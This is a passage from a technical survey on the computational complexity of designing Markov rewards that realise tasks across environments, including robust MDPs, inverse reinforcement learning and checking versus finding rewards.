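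An agent that does this ends up staying in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second. If rewards depend only on the state, state 1 must have a higher reward than state 2 in the first environment and a lower one in the second, so no single reward function works for both.

The proof covers only these state-only rewards, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar conflicts arise when rewards also depend on the action. An example derived from the definitions confirms this for state-action rewards. Suppose the cleaning robot starts in the kitchen with γ = 1/2, and the task is that SM and MS tie and both beat MM. In one flat, the robot changes rooms after every job, so the kitchen gets twice as many discounted visits as the hall. The tie then requires the extra reward for sweeping instead of mopping to be twice as large in the hall as in the kitchen. In the other flat, the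 robot moves to the hall after the first job and stays there, so the rooms get equal discounted visits and the extra rewards must be equal. One reward function can meet both conditions only if the extra rewards are 0, and then SM and MS don't beat MM.

A reward that depends on the next state resolves this conflict. A job in the hall leads to the kitchen in the first flat and back to the hall in the second, so its reward can differ between the two. Such a reward can no longer be replaced by its average over next states, because that average can differ from one environment to another.

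### When one reward works everywhere

The conflict in Abel and colleagues' example disappears if the reward may depend on the action. The 0/−1 reward then realises the task in both environments.

The same is true of every acceptable set under equal realisation, provided that γ is above 0 and every policy visits every state in every candidate environment. The menu condition for such sets doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so if a set is realisable in one candidate, the 0/−1 reward realises it in all of them, even if there are infinitely many. The designer of these tasks therefore needs to know almost nothing about the environment the agent will inhabit, whereas Abel and colleagues suggest that the designer must know precisely which environment it is.

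The guarantee can fail when policies miss some states. Consider two flats where every policy except SM is acceptable. The first is the earlier flat, where the robot starts in the kitchen and mopping the kitchen keeps it there, with the added assumption that any job in the hall takes it back to the kitchen. In the second, the robot starts in the hall, and sweeping the hall keeps it there. Mopping the hall takes it to the kitchen, and any job in the kitchen takes it back to the hall. A reward of −1 for mopping the hall realises the task in the first flat, and a reward of −1 for sweeping the kitchen realises it in the second.

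No state-action reward works in both:

- In the first flat, SS must tie with MM. The reward for mopping the kitchen must therefore be a weighted average of the rewards for sweeping the kitchen and sweeping the hall.
- In the second flat, MM must beat SM, so mopping the kitchen must earn more than sweeping it. Given the average above, sweeping the hall must then earn more than mopping the kitchen.
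- The mirror-image argument shows that mopping the kitchen must earn more than sweeping the hall, which is a contradiction.

Under range realisation, different dynamics can require conflicting rewards even when every policy visits every state. Suppose a robot either sweeps or mops each of three rooms, may mop at most one, and its choice of job doesn't affect where it goes. Let x, y and z be the extra rewards for sweeping rather than mopping the kitchen, hall and bathroom. If all three rooms get equal visits, sweeping the kitchen and bathroom must earn more than sweeping only the hall, so x + z > y. In a second flat, the kitchen gets three times as many visits as each other room, so y + z > 3x. In a third, the bathroom does, so x + y > 3z. Adding the last two inequalities gives y > x + z, which contradicts the first. No state-action reward therefore works in all three flats, although each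 flat has a suitable reward on its own.

### Ranges of probabilities

A designer may know only that each transition probability lies in some interval. The uncertainty is called "rectangular" if the probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of those for other pairs. Each comparison then has to hold in infinitely many environments.

*Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) studies a closely related checking problem, in which recommendations allow one or more actions in each state, as when a doctor offers a choice of treatments. The recommendations are safe if every policy that follows them stays within a given loss of the best policy, in every environment that the intervals allow. The paper proves that deciding whether recommendations are safe is coNP-hard, even if the reward is known exactly and each state has only one recommended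 action.

The proof uses max-cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The environment has two uncertain probabilities for each vertex, which can each take any value from 0 to 1. The loss is largest when each vertex's two probabilities are both 0 or both 1, which puts the vertex in one group or the other. The loss then rises with the number of edges between the groups, so finding the largest loss solves max-cut, which is NP-hard.

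Checking only the extreme settings of the probabilities can miss the largest loss. Song and Marrero give a three-state environment in which the loss is at most about 1.43 at the extremes but reaches about 1.63 at an intermediate setting. This can happen because the difference between two policies' values over many steps is not linear in the probabilities, even though the expected value after a single step is.

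The difficulty comes from comparing two policies in the same environment. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that one can efficiently compute a policy with the best worst-case value when the uncertainty is rectangular. One can find a single policy's worst case by choosing the least favourable probabilities separately for each state-action pair. But when two policies must be evaluated under the same probabilities, the choice that lowers one policy's value most may also lower the other's.

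Song and Marrero's theorem can be adapted to rewards. In their hard cases, the agent chooses between two actions, a and a′, in the start state and never returns there. If we subtract the loss limit from the reward for a′, the recommendation is safe exactly when a beats a′ in every allowed environment. Checking whether a given reward realises even one comparison throughout a rectangular family is therefore coNP-hard. Finding a reward for that comparison is trivial, because a reward of 1 for a in the start state and 0 for everything else always works. This adaptation is derived here and is not a published theorem, and it doesn't show how hard it is to find a reward for a longer list of comparisons.

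A designer can still get partial answers. If no reward satisfies the combined constraints from a finite sample of the allowed environments, then no reward works in all of them. To confirm that a proposed reward always ranks policy A above policy B, the designer can check that A's lowest possible value exceeds B's highest. This test can miss good rewards. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0 at the first step, and both then earn the same amount, which is between 0 and 10 depending on the environment. A's value is always 1 higher than B's, but the test fails because A's lowest value is 1 and B's highest is 10.

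Song and Marrero use bounds of this kind and sharper ones that compare actions under the same uncertain parameters. In a case study of blood-pressure treatment for about 32 million adults, they could certify alternative treatments for 93.6% of the adults, with a loss limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years. The hardness result covers the worst cases, and many practical cases are evidently easier.

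### An agent that plans for the worst case

The results so far treat each candidate environment separately. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in might instead choose the policy with the best worst-case value across all of them.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that this planning problem is NP-hard even with a finite list of environments and known costs, which the paper uses in place of rewards. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, it is also NP-hard to find a policy whose worst-case total cost is within 3.6 of the lowest possible, even though no policy can cost more than 10. Evaluating a given policy is easy, because a computer can calculate its cost in each environment in turn.

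Gradual improvement can also stop short of the best policy. In an example with three states and two candidate environments, Kitamura and colleagues find a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 that is better than every slightly different policy, although another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. The fringe argument relies on improving policies step by step, so a task defined by worst-case values would need a different test.

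As with hidden states, the difficulty of planning doesn't affect comparisons between listed policies. It disappears for an agent whose reward realises an acceptable set in the equal sense in every candidate environment. The acceptable policies are then exactly the optimal deterministic policies in each environment, so the agent can solve any one environment and the policy it finds will be optimal in all of them.

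Kitamura and colleagues' second hardness result matters more for tasks that set a minimum for each of several rewards. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy can keep several costs within a limit in every allowed environment, even when the uncertainty about transitions is rectangular. Finding an acceptable policy may therefore be difficult, although checking one listed policy against such limits remains easy.

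### Estimating values from samples

If the designer has no list of candidates, they can run the listed policies to estimate their occupancy vectors. If each policy's estimated value is off by at most e, the estimated gap between two policies is off by at most 2e. A strict comparison that holds by more than 2e in the estimates therefore also holds for the true values.

If the largest estimated margin for a list of strict comparisons is 0, the designer can conclude only that the true margin is at most 2e, so the task may still be realisable.

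The statistical guarantee depends on whether the designer chose the reward before or after collecting the data. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a policy's return lies between −20 and 20. For a reward fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 300,000 runs are enough to estimate the policy's value to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. A reward found by the linear program, however, depends on the estimates and may fit their errors, so the guarantee has to cover every possible reward at once.

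*Reward Compatibility* handles this by noting that the error is always largest for a reward whose entries are all 1 or −1, so it is enough to cover those rewards. An environment with 100 states and two actions has 2²⁰⁰ of them, but the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of this figure, so about 11 million runs are enough. A method that needs fewer runs is to find a reward with one set of data and test it on fresh runs, for which the smaller bound applies to each policy.

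Ties are much more fragile. Suppose again that SM and MS should tie and both beat MM. The kitchen and hall actually get 1.33 and 0.67 discounted visits, but the designer estimates 1.34 and 0.66. Rewards of 0.33 for sweeping the kitchen, 0.67 for sweeping the hall and 0 for mopping make SM and MS tie exactly under the estimates, but MS beats SM by 0.01 under the true dynamics. More data would shrink this gap but seldom remove it.

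The designer can get around this in two ways. One is to replace each tie with a tolerance, letting the two values differ slightly in either direction, which keeps the constraints linear. The other, for acceptable sets whose policies must tie for best, is to use the 0/−1 reward, which avoids this problem as it does rounding errors. If some policies never reach some states, the designer still has to find out which transitions are possible, and rare ones are easy to miss. A transition with a probability of 1% has about a 1% chance of never appearing in 460 attempts.

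### Learning every reward that fits an expert

Sometimes the designer can't write down the acceptable policy and can only watch an expert. The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards that make the expert's policy optimal. When there are few enough states to list, known algorithms can estimate this set from a number of samples that grows at most quadratically with the number of states.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli showed in 2024 that this approach does not scale to large environments, and they extended the result in *Reward Compatibility*. They consider linear environments, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. In these environments, the number of samples needed for ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the number of states, S. But any algorithm that reliably estimates the feasible set may have to observe the expert's action at least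 S times.

The proof uses a problem with one decision, in which the agent starts in one of S states and chooses between two actions. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, so with weight θ their rewards are θ and 0 in every state. If the expert always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 fits its behaviour, but if it takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 fits. An algorithm that observes the expert in fewer than S states can't rule out an exception in a state it hasn't checked, so it can't determine which of these two sets of weights is correct.

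This lower bound applies when the algorithm has to learn the expert's policy from samples. If the policy is known in every state, an algorithm can estimate the feasible set in a linear environment with a number of samples that doesn't depend on S. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a designer who supplies the acceptable policies.

### Measuring how well a reward fits

The feasible set does not distinguish a reward that narrowly fails from one that fails badly. In the example above, a single exception reduces the set from all weights between 0 and 1 to the weight 0 alone. But if each start state is equally likely and θ = 1, the expert loses only 1/S on average from the exception.

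Lazzati and colleagues therefore measure the expert's shortfall, J*(r) − J^E(r), where J*(r) is the highest expected total reward any policy can earn under a reward r, and J^E(r) is what the expert earns. Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over cake and soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup gives a shortfall of 0.01. Lowering the reward for the muffin to 0 raises the shortfall to 1. Neither reward is in the feasible set, but the first explains the expert's choice much better.

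Instead of trying to describe every suitable reward, their algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes one reward at a time and decides whether its shortfall is below a chosen threshold. It works in four steps:

1. Explore the environment, collecting enough data to plan well for any reward that might come later.
2. Average the total reward that the expert earned in the demonstrations, which estimates J^E(r).
3. Use the exploration data to estimate J*(r).
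4. Subtract the first estimate from the second and compare the result with the threshold.

The second step avoids the earlier lower bound because an average over demonstrations can be accurate even if the expert never visited most states. States that the expert rarely visits have little effect on its return.

The table gives upper bounds on the data CATY-IRL needs, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. "Tabular" means the states are listed individually.

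| Environment | Expert demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | H³SA log(1/δ) / e² | H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / e² |
| Tabular, with linear rewards | H³d log(1/δ) / e² | H³SA (S + log(1/δ)) / e² |
| Linear | H³d log(1/δ) / e² | H⁵d (d + log(1/δ)) / e² |

The symbols mean the following:

- S and A are the numbers of states and actions.
- H is the number of steps in each episode. Rewards are not discounted here, and they may differ from step to step.
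- d is the number of features.
- e is the largest allowed error in the estimated shortfall, for any of the rewards to be classified.
- δ is the allowed probability that some error exceeds e.

Neither bound depends on the number of states in the linear case, but in the tabular case, doubling a large number of states roughly quadruples the exploration needed. Lazzati and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can manage with substantially less exploration in the tabular case when there are many rewards to classify. Halving e quadruples the data needed in every case.

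Classifying only a few rewards in a tabular environment takes less data. The number of demonstrations needed grows with H² log(N/δ)/e², where N is the number of rewards, and doesn't depend on the number of states. For one reward, 20-step episodes, e = 1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 14,000 demonstrations. The constant in the proof would give a quarter of this, apparently because it uses a range of H for the total reward, although rewards between −1 and 1 give a range of 2H. This difference doesn't affect the rates in the table.

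The same bounds hold for an imperfect expert if the designer knows a range that contains the expert's true shortfall. CATY-IRL then measures how far the estimated shortfall lies outside that range.

### Why a compatible reward may not realise the task

CATY-IRL can misclassify a reward whose shortfall is within e of the threshold. A designer can lower the threshold by e to avoid accepting bad rewards, or raise it by e to avoid rejecting good ones, but either change makes the other error more likely. For any e above 0, CATY-IRL cannot establish that a shortfall is exactly 0.

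Even a shortfall of exactly 0 wouldn't show that the reward realises the task, since other policies may tie with the expert's. The designer would also have to estimate the gaps between the expert's policy and the others. The shortfall is still a sensible measure for explaining behaviour, since watching an expert reveals little about how the expert would rank the alternatives.

The designer may also be unable to explore. If the only data come from recorded episodes, even infinitely many may not determine the shortfall. In an example from *Reward Compatibility*, an expert always takes action 1, which leads to a state that gives no further reward, so the recordings never include action 2. If action 2 leads to the same state, the expert's shortfall is 0, but if it leads to a state that gives a reward of 1, the shortfall is 1. Lazzati and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest shortfalls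 consistent with the recordings.

That gap in the data matters when evaluating a particular reward. But a designer who can choose the reward and knows that the expert always takes action 1 can assign 0 to action 1 and −1 to action 2, which makes the expert's policy optimal wherever action 2 leads.

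## Is checking a given reward easier than finding one?

A designer who already has a reward may want to know whether it suits a new task. The checking problem is to decide whether a given reward realises a given task in a given environment. In the finding problem, only the environment and the task are given, and the goal is to decide whether any reward realises the task and, if so, to find one. With rewards, checking is sometimes as hard as finding and sometimes much harder, even though checking a solution is usually easier than finding one.

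### How to check a reward

A computer checks a policy ordering by solving linear equations for the start-state value of every listed policy and then testing each comparison. For a trajectory ordering, it only has to add up discounted rewards.

An acceptable set also involves unlisted policies, but the fringe argument holds for any fixed reward, so the acceptable policies only have to beat the fringe. Under equal realisation, the computer doesn't even have to evaluate the fringe policies one by one. It takes each acceptable policy in turn:

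1. Calculate the policy's value from every state.
2. For every state and every other action, calculate what the agent would earn from that state by taking the action once and then returning to the policy.
3. If switching to the action in that state would make the policy unacceptable, require that the policy visits the state and that the action earns less there.

The acceptable policies must also have the same start-state value. Under range realisation, the computer must also calculate the fringe policies' values and compare the best fringe policy's value with the worst acceptable policy's.

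The first two steps are the same as one round of policy iteration, a planning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), a survey first published in 1995, reports that evaluation takes on the order of |S|³ operations and improvement |A||S|². For 100 states, four actions and ten acceptable policies, checking takes about 7 million operations, while solving the linear program that finds a reward takes over a thousand times as many. The menu test also finds rewards without a linear program, so this gap matters mainly for range realisation and policy orderings.

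The computer can instead solve the environment, which means finding the highest possible value from every state. Littman and colleagues describe a linear program for this with one unknown per state and one constraint per state-action pair, so the example needs 100 unknowns and 400 constraints. A state's menu is the set of actions that achieve the highest value there. The reward realises the task in the equal sense if every acceptable policy follows the menus in the states it visits and no fringe policy does.

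Both methods reject the reward in the earlier example where "always sweep" ties with the policy that changes only the hall's action. The first rejects it because "always sweep" never visits the hall, and the second because the best policy mops the kitchen.

Evaluating a policy is easier to divide among many processors than finding an optimal one. Goldsmith and colleagues show that when the states are listed explicitly, evaluating a plan that may contain loops is complete for probabilistic logarithmic space. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) describes this class as highly parallelisable. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* explains that finding an optimal policy probably can't be sped up this way, because the problem is P-complete.

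### Turning a checker into a finder

When rewards can be any real numbers, finding a suitable reward is not much harder than checking a given one. Suppose a checker returns a failed comparison whenever it rejects a reward. The rewards that satisfy a strict comparison all lie on one side of a hyperplane, so each failure rules out a large region. The ellipsoid method can repeatedly test a reward and use the failed comparison to shrink the region that might contain a solution. After polynomially many rounds, it either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. The number of rounds depends on the number of state-action pairs and the digits in the input, not on the number of comparisons. This applies a standard argument about linear programs to rewards.

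The same relationship holds in other optimisation problems. In *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, Bulut and Ralphs (2021) start from a known solution and look for the objective closest to a given estimate that makes this solution optimal. In reward design, the solution is a policy's occupancy vector and the objective is the reward. Bulut and Ralphs cite a 2001 result by Ahuja and Orlin that this inverse problem can be solved in polynomial time whenever the ordinary problem, finding the best solution for a given objective, can.

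They then consider problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Deciding whether a suitable objective lies within a given distance of the estimate is coNP-complete. At distance 0, this becomes the problem of checking whether the estimate itself works, which is also coNP-complete, so searching among nearby objectives doesn't raise the complexity. This no longer holds when the unknown numbers are in the constraints. Bulut and Ralphs mention a network problem in which choosing a centre takes polynomial time but recovering some of the missing distances is NP-hard.

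If rewards must be 0 or 1, an efficient check also no longer gives an efficient search, because the candidates are separate points rather than a region the search can shrink. Checking a reward remains in P, but Abel and colleagues show by reduction from 3-SAT that finding one is NP-hard.

Goldsmith and colleagues find a similar pattern in planning. If evaluating a plan is complete for some class C, deciding whether a good plan exists is typically complete for NP^C, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with the help of C. For example, when the states are listed explicitly, evaluating a fixed sequence of actions is easy, but deciding whether a good sequence exists is NP-complete.

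### Tasks described by a formula

A short description of a task can make even checking a reward hard. Suppose a robot cleans n rooms in a fixed circuit, sweeping or mopping each one. A policy is a list of n two-way choices, so a Boolean formula can define which policies are acceptable. "Mop the kitchen or the hall" is one such formula, and with 100 rooms, three quarters of the 2¹⁰⁰ policies satisfy it.

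All policies tie under a reward that is 0 everywhere, so this reward realises the task only if no policy is unacceptable. This happens exactly when the formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true for every combination of choices. Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is coNP-complete, so checking this reward is coNP-hard.

Checking any other reward is also in coNP. A reward fails under equal realisation if some acceptable policy is suboptimal or some unacceptable policy is optimal, and a computer can verify either in polynomial time. Under range realisation, the certificate of failure is an unacceptable policy that is at least as good as an acceptable one. Checking is therefore coNP-complete in both senses. This result is derived here rather than taken from a published theorem about rewards.

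Goldsmith and colleagues study an analogous problem in planning, using partially ordered plans, which leave the order of some actions open. In their example, an agent builds a sand castle. Digging produces a moat half the time. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, but a failed attempt may destroy the moat. One plan contains three digs and two attempts, and allows the third dig to come before or after the first attempt. The plan succeeds with probability about 0.656 if the third dig comes before that attempt and about 0.672 if it comes after.

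A plan that allows ten actions in any order covers 3,628,800 sequences. Deciding whether every sequence is good enough is coNP-complete, although the states are listed and each sequence is easy to evaluate.

To find a reward for a formula task under equal realisation, the designer has to know whether the acceptable policies form a non-empty menu set. This combines two questions:

- Is any policy acceptable? This is in NP, because one acceptable policy proves the answer is "yes".
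- If two policies are acceptable, is every mixture of their choices acceptable too? This is in coNP, because two acceptable policies with an unacceptable mixture prove the answer is "no".

Problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question in this way form the class Dᴾ. Bulut and Ralphs argue that this class suits many optimisation problems better than the usual label "NP-hard", because verifying that a value is optimal requires showing both that some solution achieves it and that no solution does better.

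If the designer already knows one acceptable policy, proposing a reward is easy, and the only hard part left is the coNP question of whether that reward works. The designer starts from the known policy and switches the cleaning method in one room at a time, leaving the other rooms unchanged. If the new policy still satisfies the formula, that room's menu includes both methods. Otherwise it includes only the original. With 100 rooms, this takes 100 evaluations of the formula. If any reward realises the task in the equal sense, the 0/−1 reward for these menus does.

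Deciding whether any reward realises a task is coNP-hard in both senses of realisation. The reduction takes any formula and adds two rooms. A policy is acceptable if it makes the formula false or mops exactly one of the two extra rooms. If nothing makes the formula true, every policy is acceptable and the all-zero reward realises the task. If some choices make it true, fixing them leaves the exclusive-or task in the two extra rooms, which no reward can realise. When an acceptable policy is known, the problem is also in coNP, because every "no" answer has a short certificate. Checking and finding are therefore equally hard in this case.

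### Hard checks with listed states

Checking a reward can be hard even when the task description is simple and the states are listed. In Banihashem and colleagues' menu problem, every policy within ε of the best must follow the menu. A 0/−1 reward always works if it is scaled up enough, but checking whether a given reward works is coNP-complete, by the derivation below.

Suppose a building has one-way doors, and a robot earns a reward only for reaching the exit. Let ε be large enough that every policy that reaches the exit counts as nearly optimal, but small enough that no other policy does. In the library, the menu allows only waiting, so the reward fails if some policy takes the robot through the library to the exit. A memoryless policy always leaves a given room by the same door, so its route to the exit can't visit a room twice. Deciding whether there is a route through the library to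 the exit that never repeats a room is a classic NP-complete problem when the doors are one-way.

If every policy visits every state, checking is easy again. For each forbidden action, the designer can force that action, compute the highest value still achievable, and test whether it is within ε of the optimal value.

Using several rewards can also make checking hard. In Miura's framework, a policy is acceptable if it reaches a minimum on each reward. When the designer lists both the good and the bad policies, checking only requires evaluating them. If unlisted policies also count as bad, as in the original definition of an acceptable set, checking also requires determining whether any of them reaches every minimum. For example, two rewards can give opposite scores to mopping, with minimums that accept a policy only if the rooms it mops have a total weight of exactly 14.

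If the rooms weigh 3, 5, 6, 9 and 14, the designer might list only the policy of mopping the room that weighs 14 and sweeping the rest. The unlisted policy of mopping the rooms that weigh 5 and 9 instead also meets both minimums, so these rewards fail. In general, checking requires deciding whether some of the weights add up to a given total, which is NP-complete. A subset with that total proves that the rewards fail, so checking is coNP-complete. No published theorem covers this version.

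### When finding is easier than checking

For some tasks, finding a reward takes almost no computation. The 0/−1 reward makes any given policy optimal, and it is easy to check because no policy can earn more than 0. Other rewards may be much harder to check because their best value may not be obvious. The designer can choose a reward with a simple proof, but the checking problem includes every possible reward.

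In succinct environments where the agent takes only a few steps, checking one comparison can involve counting a very large number of outcomes. Suppose policy A picks a random setting of 20 variables and earns 1 if the setting makes a formula true, while policy B earns 1/2 for certain at the same time. To check whether A beats B under this reward, the designer has to know whether more than half of the 1,048,576 settings make the formula true.

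Questions of this kind are complete for PP, a class that contains both NP and coNP. Finding a reward that makes A better is trivial, because the policies differ in their first action. More generally, when the number of steps is at most polynomial, finding a reward for one comparison is NP-complete. It is in NP because a short path to a state where the policies act differently proves that a suitable reward exists.

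With an unlimited number of steps, checking a given reward and finding one are both PSPACE-complete for a single comparison. Goldsmith and colleagues report the same for small plans with loops. Finding a good plan there is no harder than evaluating one, because polynomial memory is enough to try every small plan in turn.

The gap is larger when one policy has to beat all others. Suppose a robot can stay outside and earn 0, or enter a succinct environment where the only reward is −1 for a breakdown. Staying outside is strictly best exactly when no policy is certain to avoid a breakdown forever. Deciding this is EXP-complete, because the robot's choices and the random events can imitate the two players in a long board game. Finding a reward that makes staying outside strictly best is easy, because a designer can give the robot −1 for entering.

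The same happens when the agent can't see the state. Suppose each state gives one observation, and the agent can stay outside a room or enter it. If it enters, the environment picks a random clause from a logical formula and shows the agent the clause's variables one at a time. The agent sets each to true or false without knowing which clause was picked, and gets −1 if the clause ends up false. A deterministic memoryless policy gives each variable a fixed value, so it is certain to avoid the penalty only if those values satisfy every clause. Checking whether this reward makes staying outside strictly best is therefore coNP-complete.

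Checking can be harder still when the rival policies choose actions at random. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) reports that deciding whether a memoryless policy can reach a goal with at least a given probability is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Deciding whether policies can reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is NP-complete if their memory has a constant size, and undecidable if it is unlimited. Vlassis and colleagues note that optimising such policies remains NP-hard even when costs depend only on the state.

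Checking a given reward is undecidable when competing policies can use their whole history in an endless discounted run. If staying outside earns a fixed amount, it is optimal exactly when no policy inside can earn more, and no algorithm can decide this in general. Finding a reward that makes staying outside optimal still takes no computation, since the 0/−1 reward does so.

### Why easy finding does not make design easy

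The 0/−1 reward only encodes a policy the designer already has. If a designer wants a robot to deliver as many parcels as possible, a natural reward is 1 for each delivery. To write the 0/−1 reward instead, the designer first has to find the best delivery policy, which is the planning problem the robot was supposed to solve. Bowling and colleagues object that a designer with an acceptable policy hardly needs a reward, and their objection is strongest in this case.

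The policy itself may be short. Liberatore points out that even undecidable problems can have very short answers, such as the single bit that answers the halting problem. A designer who happens to know a good policy can therefore turn it into a reward at once, even though nobody could have calculated the policy. But if someone only claims that a policy delivers the most parcels, verifying the claim means checking the delivery reward against that policy, which is the hard problem again.

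In other cases, the natural reward is short but the best policy isn't. Liberatore's result implies that in some succinct environments, probably no short circuit can compute an optimal policy. The 0/−1 reward for such a policy can't be short either, because a short circuit could then compute the policy's action by comparing the rewards of the available actions.

The method also assumes that the policy needs no memory. In many of the test problems in *My Brain is Full* (2013), policies with a few memory settings did much better than the best policy without memory. A 0/−1 reward for a policy with memory has to depend on the memory setting as well as the environment's state, so it is generally not a Markov reward in the original environment.

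### Costs in each setting

In the table, "derived" means the result follows from a short argument and is not a published theorem about realising tasks. "Immediate" means the designer can write down a suitable reward without solving a planning problem.

| Setting | Checking a given reward | Finding a reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed states and policies, any real rewards | In P | In P | Published by Abel and colleagues, except that checking an acceptable set is derived |
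| Policy ordering, rewards of 0 or 1 for the next state | In P | NP-complete | Published by Abel and colleagues |
| Acceptable set in the range sense, rewards of 0 or 1 | In P | In NP, but whether it is NP-hard is unknown | Derived, apart from the unknown |
| Acceptable set given by a formula, one acceptable policy known | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Both derived |
| Menu that every policy within ε of the best must follow | coNP-complete | Immediate, but the cheapest change is NP-hard | Checking derived, finding published by Banihashem and colleagues |
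| Two rewards with minimums, all unlisted policies bad | coNP-complete | Unknown | Checking derived |
| Succinct environment, one comparison, polynomially many steps | PP-complete | NP-complete | Both derived |
| Succinct environment, one comparison, unlimited steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | Both derived |
| Succinct environment, one known policy against all others | EXP-complete | Immediate | Both derived |
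| Hidden states, one known policy against deterministic memoryless rivals | coNP-complete | Immediate | Both derived |
| Hidden states, one known policy against rivals that use their whole history, endless run | Undecidable | Immediate | Both derived, checking from Madani and colleagues' theorem on planning |
| Transition probabilities known only to within ranges, one comparison between first actions | coNP-hard | Immediate | Both derived, checking from Song and Marrero's theorem on recommendations |
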